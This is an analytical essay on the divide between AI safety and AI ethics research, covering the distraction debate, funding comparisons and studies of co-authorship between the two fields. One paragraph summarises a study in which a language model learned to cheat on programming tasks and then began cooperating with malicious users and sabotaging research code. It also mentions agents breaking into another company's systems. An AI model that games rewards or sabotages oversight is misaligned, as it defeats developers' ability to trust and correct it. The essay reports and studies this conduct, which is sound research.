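In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that a purely technical agenda could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and that technologists should not decide alone which risks and harms count. Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Raji and Dobbe's argument is mainly about what causes accidents, so crash reports can support or weaken it. Lazar and Nelson's argument about who should decide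 would hold even if every accident came from a coding error, because someone would still have to choose which errors to fix first.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) later turned these objections into a plan for testing a system at three levels: what it can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once it is widespread. For false medical information, a tester would check the model's answers, then whether users believed them, then the effects on public health. The researchers found that most existing tests covered only the first level.

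Testing a model alone can miss failures that arise when people use it. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes an Oxford experiment in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and tried to work out what the condition might be and where to seek help. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The models are now old, and newer ones may question users more effectively.

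### Failures that need no social setting

The best reply to the critics is that some failures appear in a laboratory, where no customers, hospitals or roads are involved. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the research project's own code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

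This is reward hacking, one of the five problems listed in 2016, and it fits the definition of an accident well. People wrote the tasks that the model could cheat on, and a company in a hurry may leave such flaws in place. But better management alone would not have revealed that a change of wording could stop the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. Uber's reforms after the Tempe crash also show the need for both organisational and technical work. The company set up a safety department independent of its developers and put a second person back in the car. It also rewrote the software so that reclassifying a pedestrian no longer erased their tracking history. All of these changes would count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

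Researchers could measure how much each kind of cause contributes by varying both at once. In a driving simulator, they might test old and new software, each with and without a system that warns inattentive operators. Suppose the old software without warnings leads to 100 collisions, either improvement alone reduces them to 20, and both together reduce them to four. Each improvement alone prevents 80% of the collisions, so dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% would make no sense. A company could still compare the improvements' costs and find out whether one makes the other less effective.

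Real incidents are harder to analyse because investigators rarely have the data. After the Williston crash, only Tesla could retrieve the car's records. The NTSB asked for a standard set of data on automated driving, including the number of miles driven with it. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether a type of crash is common or just well documented. AI laboratories have an advantage because they can repeat an incident. OpenAI could rerun the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face against a copy of that company's systems. It could close the message board in one set of runs, use differently trained agents in another and have staff watch a third. It could then publish how often each change stopped the agents.

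## Whether concern about catastrophe takes attention and money from present harm

Rerunning an incident like the one at Hugging Face takes money and skilled staff, and so does finding out why a program refuses disabled people's benefit claims. Many people in AI ethics think they are losing a competition for both. Their distraction argument has three premises:

- The attention and money available for problems with AI are limited.
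- Work on catastrophe and work on present harm draw on the same supply.
- When they compete, catastrophe wins.

If these premises are true, more concern about catastrophe means less help for people whom AI is already harming. But the premises may hold for some groups and not for others. For example, a committee has limited time for hearings, while a newspaper reader can more easily worry about two problems at once.

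### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation, the warning people remember. It also asked for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm, and cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks.

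The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on AI development cited "Stochastic Parrots". In response, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* said that the harms were "real and present" and followed from the acts of people and corporations. It called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper and by then worked at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave it about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

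Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address harm that people were already suffering, but the statement itself did not mention any. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

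In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race and investors to spend, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion. These objections are partly separate from the three premises, because if executives control the agenda, people with complaints about present harm may lose out even when attention is plentiful.

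Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction had these effects. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and pointed out that tobacco and energy executives had dominated policy discussions by playing down risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which gives him an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the examples. One is awkward for Nature's editors, because Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, argued that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Executives who want to avoid regulation can therefore dismiss catastrophe as a distraction, or talk about it to avoid discussing the products they already sell.

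### The reverse charge

Some people make the opposite accusation, that critics in AI ethics draw attention away from a much larger danger. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find the two sides accusing each other about equally. Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on safety, instead concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. In his view, safety researchers rarely objected to ethics research itself but were annoyed at being told to stop talking about extinction.

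Häggström's nearest example from the safety side is Hinton's remark that ranked bias below the replacement of humans. Hinton added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", and Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting those words when they quoted Hinton. Tegmark's comment that other issues cease to matter after extinction is harder to reconcile with sympathy for both causes. Häggström did not count statements systematically. People with more money also have less reason to complain about who gets it, so an imbalance in complaints does not show which side is more generous.

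The philosopher Huw Price made a more careful version of the reverse charge. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) called the editorial in Nature "little short of reckless". His rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested the airlines' rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. He compared Nature's editors with the managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold.

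Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but a funder cannot use it to decide how much to spend. A foundation could take extinction seriously and still give most of its money to people who have lost their benefits. Price wanted one community to deal with both kinds of risk.

Häggström thinks the crucial question is whether the risk of extinction is real. Anyone who calls concern about that risk a "distraction" has already assumed an answer, since a cook who ignores the telephone to put out a fire is not distracted. Evidence that money had moved from work on discrimination to work on extinction risk would therefore not prove that it should have stayed where it was.

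### A smaller share, less money, or a loss that safety caused

Häggström also explains why growth in one field need not hurt its neighbour. More attention to safety might take attention from ethics, or it might make people care more about AI in general, and some of that interest would then reach ethics. Suppose donors give $100 million a year to the two fields, and safety's share rises from 20% to 50%:

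| | Total | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Later, if the total stays the same | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Later, if the total doubles | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Suppose AI safety and AI ethics share $100 million, and safety's share rises from 20% to 50%. Ethics funding falls from $80 million to $50 million if the total stays the same, but rises to $100 million if the total doubles. In general, when safety's share rises from *s*₁ to *s*₂, ethics receives more money only if the total grows by a factor greater than (1 − *s*₁)/(1 − *s*₂), which in this example is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

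Whether the growth of AI safety reduced funding for AI ethics depends on what ethics would have received if safety had not grown. If ethics received $100 million but would otherwise have received $120 million, the growth of safety cost it $20 million, even if its budget rose. If it would otherwise have received $90 million, the growth of safety added $10 million. Researchers cannot observe what ethics would have received, so they have to estimate it by comparison. People who argue about distraction often use evidence of one outcome to support a claim about another. For example, a critic may cite a smaller share of funding to prove a loss, or a defender may cite a larger budget to disprove one.

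### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

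Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines, about existential risk, immediate harm or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to do so within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

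The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few would probably look true by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
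|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
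| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also considered immediate harm more likely than catastrophe and thought AI more capable of causing it. Among these participants, the premise that concern about catastrophe outweighs concern about immediate harm looks false.

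Other research supports the same conclusion. Häggström cites an experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who had read about AI safety showed more support for work on AI ethics problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) complain that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. In their tests of campaign messages, concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to campaign on AI, so they would have had good reason to use the extinction message if it worked better.

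These experiments do not establish how legislators or funders behave. A participant can rate two risks nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on both. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Their participants also saw five headlines only once, whereas a minister may hear from the same company executives for months, and the public's worries are only one influence on the minister's decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not against its effects on political agendas, funding or regulators.

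### What legislators and officials did

Häggström (as well as Swoboda and colleagues) relies on an analysis by Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, of what happened after the open letters of 2023. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and their organisations held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in existential risk searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that Buolamwini founded. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Every kind of interest in AI was growing after the release of ChatGPT, so this evidence is weak, and Grunewald did not present it as proof.

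Legislators kept working on present harm. Between June and November 2023, members of the US Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes, interference in elections and the labelling of AI content, among other subjects. Introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one, so counting bills tends to overstate attention. California is a better test because its governor had to decide which bills to sign. In 2024 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. He worried about the burden on companies and objected that a law about the largest models would overlook dangers from smaller ones. The outcome was close to the reverse of the usual complaint that concern about catastrophe takes attention from present harm.

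The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. British officials said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it with climate summits, where governments discuss global warming and leave much local pollution to national authorities. The comparison works only if national authorities address the harms left to them.

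Helfrich, in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, called existential risk largely "a bugbear and a distraction", and cited the summit as an example of the British government's preoccupation with it. But she also said that people who shared her view organised an "AI Fringe" around the summit, with sessions on the effects of AI on underrepresented communities. This looks like the spillover that Häggström had in mind, although taking part in the Fringe gave people less influence than being in the room with ministers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. These included cyber attacks and terrorist content, which an institute for AI security would also study.

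The second premise is plausible within a single government body, because its staff share one budget. In 2025 Britain removed bias from its institute's remit but kept weapons and the control of advanced systems, so the institute dropped a present harm and kept its work on catastrophe. The American government's change that year needs a different explanation, because its officials reportedly dropped safety and fairness together.

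A researcher could improve on these examples by classifying every hearing and bill on AI by the harm it concerned, from several years before 2023 to the present. That would show whether attention to present harm fell. If it did, the researcher would also need to know which proposals legislators dropped and what they took up instead to find out why.

### Where the money comes from

The funders of AI safety are growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects public figures and estimates for the main ones, and warns that some of the money may be counted twice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. According to the *Bulletin*'s notes, the total on Longview's website rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026.

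Foundations concerned with present harm have also made large pledges. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million without giving a timetable. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations, which included the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, committed $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. The figures compare as follows:

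| Source of money | Main purpose | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | Safety | About $354 million in 2026 | First half of the year, doubled |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Safety | $100 million in 2026 | Plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safety | $20 million to $40 million in 2026 | Plan |
| Ten philanthropies, 2023 | Present harms | More than $200 million | Pledge with no timetable |
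| Humanity AI, 2025 | Effects of AI on society | $500 million over five years | Pledge |

The three safety funders in the table would together spend between $474 million and $494 million in 2026, compared with an average of $100 million a year from Humanity AI. The difference is large, but the figures are too incomplete to give the ratio of funding between the two fields. Longview directs other people's money, so another funder may report the same grant. The table omits the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave away about $1 billion for all causes in 2025, because it did not publish all its AI safety grants. Humanity AI supports work on education and culture as well as on discrimination. The table also leaves out company salaries and government institutes, and much research on unfair algorithms takes place in law schools and human rights groups that nobody lists as AI funders.

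The table still provides some evidence on two of the three outcomes. Safety's share of philanthropic money has probably grown. There is no sign that funding for ethics has fallen in absolute terms, since the first large fund for AI ethics had only $27 million in 2017. Foundations also kept making grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and to DAIR, Gebru's institute, after the open letters.

The two fields have largely different donors, which counts against the second premise. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of AI ethics, while most of the money for safety comes from donors close to effective altruism. If the safety donors lost interest in AI, they might well give to pandemic prevention or animal welfare instead of to research on discrimination. The supply of money is also not fixed. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of about $370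 billion in philanthropic assets that could allow $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year across many causes. Most of this money may never reach AI safety, but the prospect of it makes competition over existing grants look less important than competition to persuade new donors.

Grant records could show whether safety's growth has caused a loss. A researcher would take foundations that funded AI ethics before 2023, separate those that later took up safety from those that did not, and compare how their grants for ethics changed. Suppose foundations that took up safety raised their ethics grants from $10 million to $11 million, while similar foundations that did not take it up went from $10 million to $14 million. The estimated effect is

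(11 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −3,

a loss of $3 million, even though every foundation gave more to ethics. The estimate is good only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A foundation may take up safety because its directors have already lost interest in discrimination, so the researcher would also need board papers or interviews about why they changed course.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 offers another test. It removed a large safety funder for reasons unrelated to AI, and many of the fund's applicants had to look elsewhere. If safety and ethics compete for the same money, foundations that helped the affected safety projects should have given less to ethics than foundations that did not. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so comparing grants before and after the collapse would mix the effects of the two events. Comparing the two groups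 of foundations would largely avoid that problem, because ChatGPT affected both.

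## How separate the two bodies of research are

Safety and ethics have largely different donors, but their researchers can still write papers together and discuss each other's work. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often they write papers together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure how often researchers in one field discuss the other.

### Who writes papers together

For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the series cover AI in general or language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They listed 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and kept the papers that contained at least one of them. In a test on papers of known type, the ethics terms matched 80% of the ethics papers but also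 56% of the papers that should have been excluded, so Roytburg and Miller had a language model discard every paper whose main subject was neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions agreed with 109 and 113 of them.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of terms it matched from both lists. A score of 1 made it a "pure" safety paper, 0 made it a pure ethics paper, and anything in between made it mixed. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed. They scored each author in the same way, combining all of that author's papers. They also drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors.

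Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links joined two members of the same field. They used this share to measure homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves.

That figure means little until one knows what random pairing would produce. The network contained 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If these 2,236 people had chosen partners at random, the share of pairs within one field would have been about

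(1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² = 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505.

So about half of all collaborations would stay within a field even if people chose partners without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller made a similar check by computer, shuffling the authors' field labels many times and, separately, rewiring the links between authors at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily in the real network was higher than either kind of chance could plausibly explain.

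However, the calculation leaves out the 2,328 mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That cannot be right, because a paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to score both 1 and 0. A network of pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100% by definition, and every link between the fields must involve a mixed author.

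Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted the mixed authors, but they seem to have assigned each one to a single field. They report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher, stay within the field. These figures are consistent with the 83.1% if about 47% of links join two safety researchers, 36% join two ethics researchers and 17% cross between the fields. Those shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a third group. The chance baseline is still about 51% when recalculated from them, but the result then describes people who lean towards one field, many of whom have done some work that matched the other field's terms.

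It is hard to tell how much work spans both fields, because the lists of terms used to classify authors were broad. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" all counted as safety terms, so someone who wrote about an audit of a biased hiring program could be classified as a mixed author just for describing how the auditors validated their results. *Whose Safety?* puts reliability and explainability in a class separate from safety, so many of these authors would be classified differently under its scheme.

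A more serious problem is that the field labels come from the same papers as the collaborations. Suppose a lawyer and an engineer who have never worked on each other's subjects write two papers together about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. If these are their only papers in the collection, both count as safety researchers, and their collaboration counts as one within safety. Some homophily would appear even if people chose their partners without regard to field. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they helped write. A better test would label people by their papers from 2020 to 2022 and count only collaborations from 2023 onwards. The published version of *Mind the Gap!* links to the data and code, so other researchers could run this test.

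### How much depends on a few people

To find out who connects the fields, Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes the 88.1% figure to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.

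Most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. In any network with a few very well-connected members, many of the shortest chains pass through them, as flights between small cities go through a few large airports. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. The real figures are about five and two percentage points higher, differences that are statistically significant but small.

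They then removed the best-connected authors to see how fragile the connections were. With 100 authors gone, the share of chains that went through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero, but the top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably took out all of them. The share also fell to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks. The change in homophily is more informative. It rose from 83.1% to 89.7% without the top 200 authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400. Prominent researchers evidently account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between fields, and less prominent people would not automatically replace them if they stopped.

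Roytburg and Miller's last measure was how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length could connect:

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One from each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With five links, 16.9% of the pairs from different fields were connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller take this as evidence of a barrier between the fields. But two ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Ethics therefore looks less like one tight community than safety does, and more like many small groups. That may be because lawyers and social scientists often write alone or with one colleague, while machine learning papers tend to have many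 authors.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the obstacles are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the fields share many subjects. A co-authorship network cannot establish this, because it does not record why two people haven't worked together. They may attend different conferences, or one may trust experiments and the other interviews, and the network would look the same in either case.

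### Whether researchers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, for signs that researchers take the other field seriously, whether or not they write papers with its members. A language model assessed the full text of each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4.

The first score measured engagement, or how directly the researchers addressed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper scored 1 if they never mentioned the other field, 2 if they mentioned it in passing, 3 if its positions were a major topic, and 4 if they were the central topic. The second score measured integration, or how far the researchers brought the two fields' concerns together. Merely using a fairness measure and a robustness technique in the same experiment scored 2. A paper scored 3 if the researchers argued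 that the concerns were connected, and 4 if they built a method or proposal that served both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score below 3 as low. The two scores together place every paper in one of four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 1,700 | About 1,700 | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
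| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Most of the papers (95.4%) were classed as disengaged from the other field. The 72 papers classed as coexistence also scored low for engagement, so only 91 papers, or 2.6% of the total, discussed the other field's positions at any length.

The names of the modes suggest more than the scores can support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but an engineer who writes about mislabelled training photographs and has no reason to mention AI ethics gets the same label as one who avoids the subject on purpose. They also describe "compartmentalised coexistence" as a polite division of labour, yet a paper could be placed in this class only if it connected the two fields' concerns.

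Most of the confrontational papers came from ethics (26 of 32), and most of the bridging papers came from safety (38 of 59). This matches Häggström's impression that demands for the other side to be quiet came mainly from AI ethics. The sample may exaggerate the difference, though. FAccT and AIES accept essays that criticise an institution or a movement, while the safety papers came largely from laboratories and technical venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, and a safety researcher who wanted to attack AI ethics would probably do it on a forum. Confrontation can be deserved, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that careful criticism can expose a field's unexamined assumptions.

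A person independently scored 272 of the papers to check the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction is important when one answer is very common. If two judges each called 95% of papers disengaged and chose which ones at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the papers. Kappa would then be zero. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh obtained 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

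That is good enough for the main result but leaves the small classes uncertain. If the model wrongly labeled 1% of the disengaged papers, correcting the error would still leave disengagement above 94%, but it would add 34 papers to the other modes, more than the total labeled as confrontation.

The two studies' results are compatible because they measured different things. Half of Roytburg and Miller's established authors had matched terms from both fields, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no engagement. A researcher can publish on jailbreaks one year and biased training data the next without discussing how AI safety relates to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly instructed the model not to count the use of the other field's topics or methods as engagement.

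### Where the subjects meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mapped the subjects of the two fields. They drew up lists of the risks and remedies that each field studies, and assigned papers to entries from both lists. Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field:

- **Mainly ethics:** surveillance of workers, data collection without consent, unequal effects of climate damage, and people's lack of any way to contest an automated decision.
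- **Mainly safety:** agents that tamper with their rewards, unsafe exploration, collusion between agents, and systems that improve themselves.
- **Both:** explanations of how a system reaches its answers, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented data, changing conditions, and misuse.

Safety and ethics researchers often study the same subject with different aims. In work on explanations, ethics researchers ask whether a person can understand why a program refused them a loan and act on the reason. Safety researchers are more likely to ask what computations the model performs and whether developers can use that knowledge to monitor it. Safety researchers also test whether a system stays accurate when conditions change, while ethics researchers test whether it stays fair. A hospital that starts using its scan-reading software on a new group of patients would need both tests.

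Papers that ignore the other field still often share its subjects. Among these disengaged papers, 17% of the subjects assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. The texts of the two fields are also growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program to turn each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, and found that the two fields' numbers became more similar over the years. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper more than the reverse. The two researchers warn that some of this change may have occurred because people who use the same chatbots may begin to write alike.

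The 163 papers outside the disengaged group cover a narrower range. The two fields overlap in these papers mainly on value alignment (which values AI systems should serve) and governance (who should control them). Researchers who address both fields rarely work on technical remedies, and robustness is the clearest gap. Papers in each of the three smaller modes dealt with discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42% to 50%, compared with 35%), but they dealt less often with methods for making systems fairer (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). These differences point the same way in all three modes, but they could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons.

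Outright disagreement over particular risks and remedies was also rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a model to record the position each of the 163 papers took on each risk or remedy it discussed. Of the 1,254 positions recorded, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and 1.4% were objections. There may be few objections because researchers who confront the other field often accept that its problems exist but dispute their importance. Nobody has checked the model's records against an independent reading, so these percentages are less reliable than the engagement scores.

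The lack of this technical work could cause harm where one field's remedy interferes with the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research that found that methods for removing toxic speech from language models can bias their predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder for a program to learn both robustly and privately than to do either alone. An engineer who knows only the safety literature could make a chatbot harder to abuse but worse at serving some of its users, and the usual safety tests would show an improvement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of such conflicts. Roytburg and Miller likewise propose benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly.

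### Division or ordinary specialisation

Neither study compares safety and ethics with another pair of fields, so neither can show whether the two are unusually far apart. Researchers do not normally discuss neighbouring fields. A cardiologist who reports a drug trial does not explain what kidney specialists think about medicine, and nobody concludes from this that the two fields are in conflict.

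A good deal of separation is likely between any two fields. *Author Multidisciplinarity and Disciplinary Roles in Field of Study Networks* (2022) notes that studies of co-authorship have often found a strong tendency for researchers to write with others in their own discipline. Citations within AI show the same pattern. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced connections among 32,559 papers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision, such as one paper addressing a limitation reported in another. Each field drew on its own work more often than would be expected by chance. The widest gap, between language processing and computer vision, is not generally regarded as a schism.

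That does not show whether safety and ethics are more separate than language and vision. Roytburg and Miller found about 1.6 times as much collaboration within a field as chance would produce (83.1/50.5), but such ratios are hard to compare across studies. The highest possible ratio is about 2 with two groups of roughly equal size and about 3 with three. Citation and collaboration ratios are also hard to compare because citing a paper takes far less commitment than co-writing one.

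A fair comparison needs a measure that does not depend on the number or size of the groups. Sociologists already use one to study whether men and women write papers together. *On the relationship between set-based and network-based measures of gender homophily* (2016) defines it as the probability that a man's co-author is a man, minus the probability that a woman's co-author is a man. It is 0 if gender makes no difference and 1 if the groups never mix. Applied to the links in Roytburg and Miller's network, the calculation is

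P(co-author is in safety, for a safety researcher) − P(co-author is in safety, for an ethics researcher) = 0.85 − 0.19 = 0.66.

That is about two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation, though the overlap between labels and links inflates the figure by an unknown amount.

Nobody has published the same figure for a suitable set of neighbouring fields. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) used a similar measure to track how academic departments mixed within one research programme, so the method is well established. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students report a value of only 0.087 for the institutions behind 200 AI safety papers. They took this as a sign that collaboration across institutions holds the field together. They chose the papers by hand, and say they need a comparison field, perhaps another area of computer science,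 to learn whether the pattern is unusual.

One comparison would not be enough, because researchers in some fields keep to themselves much more than those in others. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) finds that, within language processing, machine translation researchers cite their own speciality much more than researchers in another speciality of similar size cite theirs. A useful study would label and count authors in the same way for perhaps ten pairs of neighbouring fields, such as fairness and privacy, or AI safety and computer security. The separation of safety and ethics would be ordinary if most pairs scored around 0.6, but would need an explanation if most scored around 0.3.

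Even an ordinary amount of separation could do damage if it divided researchers working on the same problem. Specialisation explains why a researcher who studies reward tampering does not cite work on the surveillance of employees, but it explains much less well why two people who both study unreliable benchmarks would ignore each other. Researchers could test for this with the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already classified. They would compare how often safety papers on benchmarks cite benchmark research from safety and from ethics, allowing for how much of each existed at the time, and then do the same for explanations and changing conditions. If papers on these shared topics cited both literatures about equally, it would matter little that safety papers rarely cite ethics research overall. If they cited only safety research, useful results would not be reaching people who need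 them.

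## What happened when biologists separated biosafety from bioethics

Biologists drew a similar boundary in February 1975, and some of the results are now visible. They met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They discussed how to keep organisms carrying this DNA inside the laboratory. They set aside biological weapons and whether anyone should alter human beings, although scientists had been debating both for years.

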